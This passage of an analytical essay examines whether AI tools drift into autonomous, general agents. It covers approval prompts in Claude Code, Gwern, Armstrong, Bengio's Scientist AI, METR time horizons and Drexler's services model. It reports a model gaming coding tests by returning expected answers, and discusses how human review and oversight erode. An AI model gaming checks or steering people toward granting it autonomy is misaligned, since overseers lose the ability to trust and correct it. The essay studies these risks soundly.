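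Anthropic had a stake in this result because it was about to replace the prompts with the checker. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, as in this experiment, a firm's alternative to human review is often automated review, which is fast and doesn't get tired.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. It reported that teams using it produced about 25% more pull requests, although teams that chose to switch may have differed from the rest in other ways. It still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

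People still exercised some judgement. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Reviewing plans is a better use of a person's time, because plans come up less often and one correction can change everything that follows.

### Why organisations may keep people anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come from slow diffusion, and they doubt that better models will soon remove people from the loop. Narayanan gave their reasons in a keynote talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He says that models improve quickly, and companies then build products on them, which some people adopt early, but organisations take decades to rearrange themselves around the technology. For example, factory owners who simply swapped their steam engines for electric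 generators were disappointed. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and to reorganise the factory to suit.

He also argues that reliability has lagged behind ability. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that their accuracy rose sharply while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose two agents are both right 70% of the time. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can give it only those and stop checking its work, but the other may fail at any task, so a person has to check everything it does. Narayanan thinks that, for now, an agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people.

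Amdahl's law also supports Narayanan's argument. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, testing and integrating it, and understanding the result well enough to answer for it. If AI does that third instantly, the whole job goes only 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan adds that AI seems to be increasing the other work. He compares the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who lets the machine do the lifting but still controls it.

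Gwern could reply that future agents will take over the other two thirds. Narayanan's point about accountability is harder to answer, because a customer or a court may want a person to be responsible however capable the machine is. His account also fits the survey by Newman and colleagues, in which 71% of developers said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

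*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, which suggests that companies are adopting AI unevenly. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said that theirs was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed flat at 22%. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit was also flat, at 37%. These figures don't show how many of the agents act without approval, so they are better evidence that agents are spreading than that people are leaving the loop.

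Slow adoption of AI is less reassuring about human review than it seems, because people can skip reviews without any reorganisation. A company may well take decades to rebuild itself around AI, but its staff can stop checking long before it has worked out what should replace the checks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviews overtook human ones within months of the new target.

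### Where the pressure is strong

The incentive to remove people exists wherever AI is faster or cheaper than the person checking it, but its strength varies widely between fields. It is strongest where delays do serious harm and mistakes are minor, or at least easy to spot and undo. Software has automated tests and saved earlier versions to return to, which is one reason it is a poor guide to the rest of the economy. There is some sign of this difference in the McKinsey survey. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing.

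Elsewhere, removing the reviewer may save hardly any time. Narayanan notes that clinical trials are the slow part of developing a medical treatment, often taking 10 to 15 years. The work that AI speeds up is a small share of the total, so by Amdahl's law, skipping two hours of expert review would barely shorten the schedule. There is little reason to give up the review when a mistake could injure patients.

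But high stakes alone do not keep people in the loop. Gwern cites the American drone programme, which grew so fast that the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee it. He sees signs that operational pressure was leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them, and notes that by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. In war, a delay can get people on one's own side killed, and many of the people harmed by a mistaken strike have no say in how carefully anyone reviews it.

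## Whether autonomy makes a system more capable, and what it takes to add it

Gwern's economic argument would hold even if tools were as clever as agents, because an agent saves the time and pay of the person who acts on the advice. But Gwern also argues that tools will be less clever, because the ability to choose actions helps a system learn and reason, even if its only job is to answer questions. If he is right, a company that avoids agents will get worse answers as well as missing out on those savings.

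Gwern uses "actions" to include both physical movements, such as moving a robot arm, and a system's decisions about which part of an input to examine closely, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on, or which experiment to run next. At each of these levels, he expects a system that chooses well to beat one that takes whatever people give it.

### The value of choosing the next test

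In some problems, the benefit of choosing each test based on earlier results is large and easy to calculate. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works. The drug works at every higher dose and at no lower one, and the chemist already knows that the top dose works. The chemist tests dose 512. If it works, the answer is 512 or lower, and if it fails, the answer is higher. Either way, 512 possibilities remain, and each further test halves that number. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

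If the chemist has to choose every test before seeing any results, they need all 1,023 tests to be sure of the answer. Only a test of dose 300 can distinguish a threshold of 300 from a threshold of 301, and the same goes for every other pair of neighbouring thresholds.

Intermediate plans split the remaining doses into *k* equal groups in each round. Each round takes *k* − 1 tests, and *r* rounds are enough when *k*ʳ = 1,024.

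| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Looking at the results once, halfway through, saves 94% of the tests. Gwern describes something similar in the mathematics of queues, where having a choice of two queues gives nearly all the benefit and a third or fourth option adds little. Running fewer tests doesn't necessarily save time, though. If each test takes a week and the laboratory has room for all of them at once, the 1,023 tests finish in one week, while the ten tests take ten weeks because they run one after another.

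Not every problem has this structure. If one of 1,024 boxes holds a prize, and opening a box reveals nothing about the others, someone who adapts may still have to open 1,023 of them. Gwern cites gains of 50% or more over simple designs for some experiments that are more ordinary, which is valuable but far less than a hundredfold.

His best example from AI is the Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it explored positions that never came up in the human games. He also describes a robot arm learning to grip. A data set of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips to learn from, but the arm can make progress by trying its best guess and improving on it.

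More recently, the company Induction Labs claimed that a model it had trained on experience the model found for itself outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer-terminal work, according to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026). This is the company's own report of one benchmark. A better test of Gwern's claim would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on data it chose and the other on data that people chose.

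### People can choose the tests too

In the dose example, the chemist chose each new dose based on earlier results. A tool could have calculated the doses instead, leaving the chemist to run the tests, and the search would still have taken ten tests. The gain comes from using earlier results to choose later tests. Removing the person saves only the time the person takes to read a number and set up the equipment.

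Some scientists want to organise research in this way. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a system in which AI continually reviews hypotheses against new results, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a more autonomous system, in which AI connected to an automated laboratory designs experiments, runs them, processes the results and starts again. When an experiment takes a week, a scientist who spends ten minutes choosing the next one hardly slows the work.

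People can't keep up with the choices inside a computation. Gwern's example is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. But these choices have no effect outside the computer. Attention is central to the language models in ordinary chat assistants, and an assistant that uses it to write an answer is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Similarly, AlphaGo played against itself without supervision, but a Go teacher could use the resulting system purely to suggest moves.

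Many of Gwern's examples therefore show that good tools make many choices internally, but not that they must act on the world without approval. His argument is stronger for systems that must learn from the outside world faster than people can approve their actions, such as the robot arm.

YouTube's recommendation software is a borderline case. It looks like a tool because it only displays suggestions, but it learns from how those suggestions affect people. Gwern reports that YouTube switched from predicting the next video to a method that accounts for how recommendations affect viewers later, and that this switch produced its largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

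### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can refuse to do anything except communicate, and then it is a tool. It therefore does as well as the tool where actions don't help, and better where they do. If *T* is the set of things a tool can do, *S* is the larger set open to an agent, and *V* is the value of the result, then:

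max *V* over *S* ≥ max *V* over *T*

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers have to train real ones. Someone with a week to learn both chess and poker will probably end up worse at chess than someone who spent the whole week on chess, even though the first person is always free to play chess. Gwern himself says the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act and must plan far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He also concedes that agents are harder to build, sometimes need more data, and can take far more computation to train, but he expects them to outcompete tools in the long run as computing power and data sets grow.

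The proof also doesn't specify what *V* includes. An agent that gives slightly better answers but occasionally deletes a customer's records scores higher than the tool only if *V* leaves out the records or gives them little weight. "At least as good" also allows a tie, and Gwern accepts that a reader could agree with the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

### A plan to turn the tool into an agent

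Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a planning tool may recommend that people turn it into an agent. Suppose people ask the tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective. If it would do the work better than people, the best plan for almost any goal is to make it an agent and give it that goal. In Karnofsky's notation, "run this software as an agent" is one of the possible actions *a*, and a capable enough tool will give it the highest score *P*. This argument doesn't depend on which kind of system learns better.

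The plan need not be so explicit. Armstrong suggests it might merely lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

One objection from Armstrong's readers was that a tool is passive and will stop when it has done what someone asked. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. Another reader pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. This objection is stronger, because a route finder ranks only routes and can't suggest that the user give it control of the car. Armstrong's argument applies only to a planner that can consider almost any action, including changes to itself, and that scores plans without counting what people lose by giving up control.

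A third reader thought future tools would probably be developed from earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents, so developers would have experience to draw on. Armstrong said that the argument clearly held in a toy example, and that the question was how far it would generalise.

The person reading the plan can also reject it, but the plan may be sensible. A chat assistant asked how to sort 10,000 invoices could reasonably recommend using an agent, without any hidden motive. One of Armstrong's readers worried that people would give a tool more autonomy through a series of small changes that each looked sensible at the time. That worry fits the Claude Code users who switched off its approval prompts. Armstrong's argument is more convincing as a prediction that tools will advise people to add autonomy, and that people will often agree, than as evidence that tools will scheme to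 escape.

### How much intelligence comes from prediction alone

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes Gwern's account of where intelligence comes from. He argues that most of a language model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a fixed collection of text. For models like GPT-3.5, he says, pretraining took 99.9% of the computation. He compares the pretrained model to a forklift, with a light "adapter" on top that turns it into a chatbot or a trading agent. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that companies will build them, and he doesn't insist on keeping a human in the loop.

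A model trained on fixed data never has to wait for the world to respond. Barak argues that no one could give a model 3.6 trillion training steps by having it act and wait for a reward. At one second per action, that would take about 114,000 years. A million copies working in parallel could finish in six weeks, which might be possible in a simulated game but not in chemistry, where each copy would need its own laboratory.

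Barak is right that a system can learn a great deal without acting. Pretrained models have learned far more chemistry from text than the novices in the laboratory trial knew. But that text came from people who had acted. Chemists chose the experiments, recorded what happened and discarded the dead ends. A model can learn what they found by predicting the text, but it is less clear how much prediction can teach it about what nobody has explored.

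One sceptic is Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with those assumptions. Models learn by correcting errors in their predictions, and Newton's physics had almost no known errors to correct. Einstein instead imagined what a falling person would feel. Zahavy's argument is hard to test because it rests on an interpretation of a single discovery, and it does not show that a machine would have to act without approval to come up with such assumptions.

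The 99.9% figure needs some care because it describes models built before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A small share of the computation can also make a large difference to what a system does. The adapter takes little computation to add, which supports Barak's theory of intelligence but weakens the hope that a pretrained model will stay a tool.

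### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals of its own. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, a system that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed in 2025. The system's core is a program called the Predictor. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05, its estimate of the probability that the statement is true.

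LawZero plans to train the Predictor differently from a language model. Verified measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code would enter the training data as facts. Everything else would enter as a record of what someone said. If a person in the data begs not to die, the Predictor should learn that the person said this, rather than learn to imitate the plea.

The training must also not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to make the prediction come true. A training process that rewarded forecasts for coming true could teach a powerful system to do the same. This rule excludes systems like YouTube's recommender, whose training depends on how its suggestions affect viewers.

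Other software then decides whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before the user sees this answer, the software has the Predictor estimate the probability of serious harm with and without releasing it. The risk with release is 30%, which is far too high, so the software withholds it.

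Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their result has the form:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They don't measure either value, but they argue that *R* is tiny because a harmful scheme would need many wrong answers that all fit together, and that *C* is small because training never rewards such a scheme.

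The result also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors working together. Bengio and colleagues have specified what sorting the data must achieve but have not completed an algorithm to do it. The forum essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expresses doubt that the method will work and predicts that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as an agent.

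Gwern would predict that a system confined to a fixed data set will fall behind agents that collect their own data. But Bengio and colleagues would let people add new observations before the next training run. This approach resembles the two-round search for the right dose, which needed 62 tests instead of 1,023. Whether it would be good enough is unknown, because the papers on LawZero's research page include no test of a trained Scientist AI.

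In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals. It now wants to show that a different kind of training can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats to earn its reward instead of doing the job.

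*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes LawZero's immediate product as a guardrail for other companies' models. So LawZero's non-agentic AI may well be used first inside systems that include agents.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make it an agent, a programmer puts it in a harness that runs the following loop:

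1. The harness sends the model the goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of the commands it can use.
2. The model writes a reply that proposes a command, such as "run the tests".
3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness adds the result, such as an error message, to the record.
5. If the record is getting too long for the model to read, the harness shortens it or saves notes to a file.
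6. The loop starts again, and ends when the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit.

Let *g* be the goal and *h* the record. The model *M* proposes *a* = *M*(*g*, *h*), the computer returns a result *o*, and the harness adds *a* and *o* to *h*. A coding agent fixing a bug might run the tests, find that line 40 failed, edit that line, and run the tests again. Each proposal is an ordinary prediction, but the model can now correct its mistakes because the record includes the result of its last proposal.

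The system is a tool by Karnofsky's definition if the harness shows each command to a person and waits for approval at step 3, and an agent if the harness runs the commands immediately. The model's weights may be identical in both cases.

### From GPT-3 to coding agents

People tried to make language models autonomous almost as soon as they had a capable enough model. In mid-2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it work on its own. By 2023, developers had given models access to the web and to other programs, and a free harness called AutoGPT let anyone give a model a goal and leave it running. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) traces the same progression in how language models are used, from answering questions to acting as assistants and then as general-purpose agents.

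The early loops mostly failed. They lost track of the goal, repeated themselves, or built on a mistake from several steps before. Some observers took this as evidence against the theory that tools become agents, since models that seemed so intelligent could get so little done on their own.

Limited memory was part of the trouble. GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so a long record soon pushed out the beginning of the task. Small error rates also compounded over many steps. If a model makes an error at 5% of steps and any error ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With errors at 1% of steps, the probability is about 61%.

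A model can get the same improvement by repairing its mistakes. If it still makes mistakes at 5% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five, that leaves uncorrected mistakes at only 1% of steps. The length of task it completes half the time then rises from 13 or 14 steps to about 69.

Pretraining gives a model little practice at recovering from mistakes. Gwern points out that experts avoid the worst ones, so records of their work rarely show how to recover. A program that has learned only from Go experts may play badly after a strange move because it has never seen such a position. He cites research showing that the damage from mistakes can grow with the square of the time spent acting, since one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where more are likely.

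Reinforcement learning on long tasks gives the model that practice. The model attempts a task many times, often taking dozens of steps per attempt, and a checker scores each outcome. Training then makes the successful sequences of actions more likely. Because the model makes mistakes during these attempts, it can learn to check its work, abandon an approach that isn't working and recognise when it has finished. Developers also gave models longer memories and better harnesses during the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from each change.

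This supports part of Gwern's argument, because the models improved by acting. But this kind of training needs a way to check the results. Tests can check programs and mechanical verifiers can check formal proofs, but in biomedicine, as Zitnik notes, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. That helps explain why agents became good at coding before most other work. Reinforcement learning also produced models that reason better even when they only answer questions, so acting during training can lead to a better tool as well as a better agent.

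*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that as developers train AI to be more effective, it will tend to become more driven and behave more like an agent. It gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected answers directly instead of writing a program that worked. The cheating itself supports a narrower claim, that training on outcomes can teach a model to pursue the score rather than the user's purpose. That is a problem even in a tool, if the person using it doesn't read the code.

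### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the progress of agents by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times as the lengths of the tasks. The figures below for the first four models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

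| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon therefore doubled about eight times in three years. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days from 2024 onwards, while later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are closer to four months.

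The recent values are the least certain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the January values for those models are somewhat too high. METR also says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody knows how far Claude Mythos Preview exceeds that.

A 16-hour horizon means that an agent has an even chance of finishing a job that takes a skilled person 16 hours, though the agent may need much less time. An even chance is too low to leave an agent alone with anything important. METR's tasks also have clear goals and results that a computer can score, unlike managing a bathroom renovation.

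Even so, an improvement from minutes to at least 16 hours is hard to reconcile with the idea, reasonable in 2023, that language models were intelligent but unable to act. The scores show that developers have made predictive models into useful agents, but because they measure a model and harness together, they don't show how much of the improvement was in the model.

### One model with two harnesses

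A test in September 2026 came closer to isolating the effect of the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, similar to small video games, that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the environments, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%.

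In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

The 37-point difference came from software around the model. A tester who tried only the standard harness would have badly underestimated what the model could do. But the harness needed a capable model. Both harnesses gave Astra repeated turns and let it act, so the result measures the value of a better loop but not of having one. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't measure how much a loop helps with questions that a model can answer in one reply.

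The two scores also complicate Barak's account. Astra had the same training in both runs, so neither more training on prediction nor more reinforcement learning can explain the gap. Better memory handling let the model use more of the ability it already had.

### Whether "tool" describes the model or its deployment

Some systems are tools because their models are limited. A programmer can put AlphaFold in a loop that predicts one protein structure after another, but no harness will make it plan a marketing campaign. GPT-3 was general enough to attempt such a plan but too unreliable to carry it out, so in 2020 a person had to stay involved with any harness.

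Whether a current general-purpose model acts as a tool or an agent depends largely on how it is deployed. The person or company running it chooses which commands it can use, whether anyone approves them and how long it can keep acting. Changing a tool into an agent may take a few lines of code or one setting, and changing it back is just as easy. A regulator therefore can't tell which of the two it is from the model's name or test scores, and a law about autonomy would also have to cover how people deploy the model.

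Training still matters, because a model that has practised long tasks makes a better agent, and one that has learned to win approval or pass tests may mislead people even when it only answers questions. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a model that itself has no goals. If it succeeds, people could trust the Predictor's answers more than those of today's models. But the Predictor would remain a tool only as long as people kept it out of a loop that acts on its predictions.

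## How narrow tools become general, singly or combined

A harness can make a narrow tool autonomous but not general. To become AGI, tools also need breadth. Developers may provide it by replacing many narrow tools with one broad model, or many limited systems may work together to do what none could do alone. In the second case, keeping each system narrow would not prevent AGI.

### The cost of one more field

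Much of what a model learns is useful in more than one field. A model that can read a table, follow an argument and write clear English doesn't have to learn these skills again for law and accounting, so one broad model can cost less to develop than many specialized ones.

Suppose a specialist model for one field costs 5 units. A general model costs 60 units for the shared skills, plus 1 unit for each field it covers. For *n* fields, the specialists cost 5*n* and the general model costs 60 + *n*. These costs are equal at *n* = 15, so the general model is cheaper for more than 15 fields.

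| Fields covered | Cost of specialists | Cost of one general model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 65 |
| 15 | 75 | 75 |
| 30 | 150 | 90 |
| 100 | 500 | 160 |

The figures are invented, so the number 15 has no significance by itself. But once somebody has paid the 60 units, extending the general model to another field costs only 1 unit, while a new specialist still costs 5. A company that owns a general model will therefore extend it even to cover one more field. It needn't be aiming at AGI to do so, which makes this one of the better arguments for the convergence claim.

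Specialists are cheaper to run because a general model is usually larger and needs more computation for each answer. Suppose a million answers cost 3 units from the general model and 1 unit from a specialist. In a new field, the general model saves 4 units on development but costs 2 units more per million answers, so the specialist becomes cheaper after two million answers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, across the market as a whole, the most advanced models are too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough.

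On these assumptions, people keep using specialized models in fields with heavy demand, such as spam filtering, and switch to the general model in the many fields where they need only a few answers. Many of the cheaper specialized models start out as general models, which developers then adapt to one job.

### General models against specialists

A general model's low price only helps if the model does the job well. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialised system with a general one fairly directly. The specialised system, o1-ioi, was a language model combined with strategies that engineers had written for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It placed in the 49th percentile at the contest, and reached a gold-medal score only under relaxed rules. OpenAI's general reasoning model o3 later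 reached a gold-medal score on the same problems under the normal rules, without those strategies.

Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary English and within the contest's time limit.

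*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared two widely used clinical assistants with three general models on 1,000 test items. The general models scored higher than the clinical assistants, and GPT-5 scored the highest.

None of these comparisons isolates breadth as the cause. OpenAI's o3 was newer than the model inside o1-ioi, the two mathematics contests had different problems, and Gemini had received extra training in mathematics. The comparisons are better evidence that specialised additions to a language model can become obsolete quickly when a stronger general model arrives, which is still bad news for a company that hopes to stay ahead by specialising. But all three fields use text, code or symbols, which make up most of what general models learn from.

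### Systems that stay narrow

By contrast, Google DeepMind's GenCast, which learned from about 40 years of weather records, only forecasts the weather. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the leading conventional forecast, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and could produce a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes.

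A chat assistant may be able to answer many questions about storms, but it can't calculate the wind at every point on a global grid the way a weather model can. It can pass the question to a weather model and explain the answer, so in this case there is no reason to replace the specialized model with the general one.

Narrow systems can also get broader without becoming general. AlphaFold at first handled only proteins, but AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and it outperformed many tools that specialised in one of these. Sharing development costs favoured the broader system, much as in the worked example, but the sharing did not extend beyond molecular biology, because knowing how a protein folds is little help in unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract.

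Some narrow tasks need broad knowledge. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) gives the example of translation. A translation system does better with some knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because any of them may come up in a text. Yet it only has to turn one text into another, and it can stop when it has finished. A tool can therefore have broad knowledge and still perform a single task. But once a model has that knowledge, adding a second task takes little extra work, as the cost example suggests.

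### Removing a field from the training data

Developers can also limit what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon, then trained several language models from scratch on the rest. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

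The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times the resistance provided by existing safeguards added after the main training. The researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Anthropic had a smaller success when it removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, filtering reduced the model's advantage over random guessing by about a third.

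These experiments show that breadth is partly a choice, because a model doesn't have to learn every subject people have written about. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information if it came with the question, for example from a search tool. A harness with web access could therefore restore much of what the filter removed. Larger models might also work out some of it from related subjects, which an experiment on small models can't rule out.

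A filtered model is still general, with one gap. Making a narrow tool by filtering would mean removing nearly every subject, and with them most of the shared skills that make a broad model good value. Filtering is therefore more promising for keeping dangerous expertise out of general tools than for avoiding generality.

### Services that build other services

Drexler's larger theory is that AI could become general without any one system becoming a general agent. He developed it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and called it Comprehensive AI Services. A service, in his sense, is a task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, that a system performs for a person or another service. A self-driving car, for instance, relies on separate services for perception, planning and steering.

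No fixed list of services could meet every demand, so the theory depends on services that develop new ones. Suppose a farmer wants a program that recognises diseases of olive trees from photographs, and nobody has made one. On Drexler's account, existing services could divide the work roughly as follows:

1. One service asks the farmer questions and works out what the program should do.
2. A second suggests a design, using components that already exist, such as an image recogniser.
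3. A third trains the program on photographs of olive trees.
4. A fourth tests it and looks for faults.
5. Others monitor the program in use, collect the farmer's complaints and produce better versions.

The finished program recognises diseases but can't build other programs, and the services that built it don't run the farm. The program and the services can each be tested separately, and a service that looks for faults can compete with the one that wrote the design.

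Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a large floor and services as tiles covering parts of it. A broad service is a large tile, and a task that nobody has automated lies in a gap. The service that develops new services is a very large tile underneath the others. It can handle tasks that lie in the gaps, but slowly, because the first customer has to wait for data collection and training.

He also suggests how software might find the right tile. It could describe each task and each service by a list of numbers, or vector, and measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

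similarity = (*q* · *k*)/(|*q*| |*k*|)

Here, *q* is the vector for the task and *k* is the vector for a service. For a task at (3, 4), a service at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, while one at (4, −3) scores 0. Vectors in real systems have tens to thousands of numbers. By 2018, search programs could find 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds.

In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) concludes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". Customers pay for particular tasks, he argues, and no task needs every skill. The market as a whole needs the ability to add skills on demand, which services that develop other services would provide. A single agent that rewrote itself to gain new skills would add danger but hardly any value, and any technology capable of building such an agent could build the services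 more easily.

If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can also automate the tasks that make up AI research, and each improvement will speed up the next. In Drexler's version, the improvement happens across a whole research system, without any machine modifying itself.

Drexler's theory supports a large part of the convergence claim, though people sometimes treat it as an alternative to AGI. He expects AI to become fully general in the tasks it can do, and denies only that this requires a general agent. He also concedes that advanced services would make such an agent easier to build, that somebody will probably build one unless people actively prevent it, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

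### Would separate services be good enough?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the theory with Drexler several times, found it plausible in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

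One of his reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. Engineers could let the parts of a system develop their own ways of sharing information, but then people might not understand what each part did. If such parts counted as services, he says, each lobe of the human brain would too.

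Drexler's report partly answers Ngo's objection by arguing that even a system trained as a single unit may divide its labour. He cites a 2017 translation model that contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a manager that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning. This shows that specialisation is useful, but it does little to meet the objection, because people hadn't chosen the specialities and couldn't easily inspect them.

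Ngo also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build one system that has them all and can learn new tasks quickly. Drexler replies that the ability to learn can be separated from the ability to perform. A translation program can run without the machinery that trained it, and a central developer can learn from millions of uses at once and then distribute a stable product.

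Developments since 2019 support Ngo's view of the components more than Drexler's. Drexler expected different services to run on largely distinct systems, but a single language model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. Developments support Drexler more on the separation of learning from use, because developers usually train a model centrally and release a version whose parameters stay fixed while people use it.

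Their remaining disagreement is about who coordinates the services. Ngo thinks combining them for an unfamiliar task requires a broad understanding of the world and possibly long-term plans. A system that can do this looks a lot like the general agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

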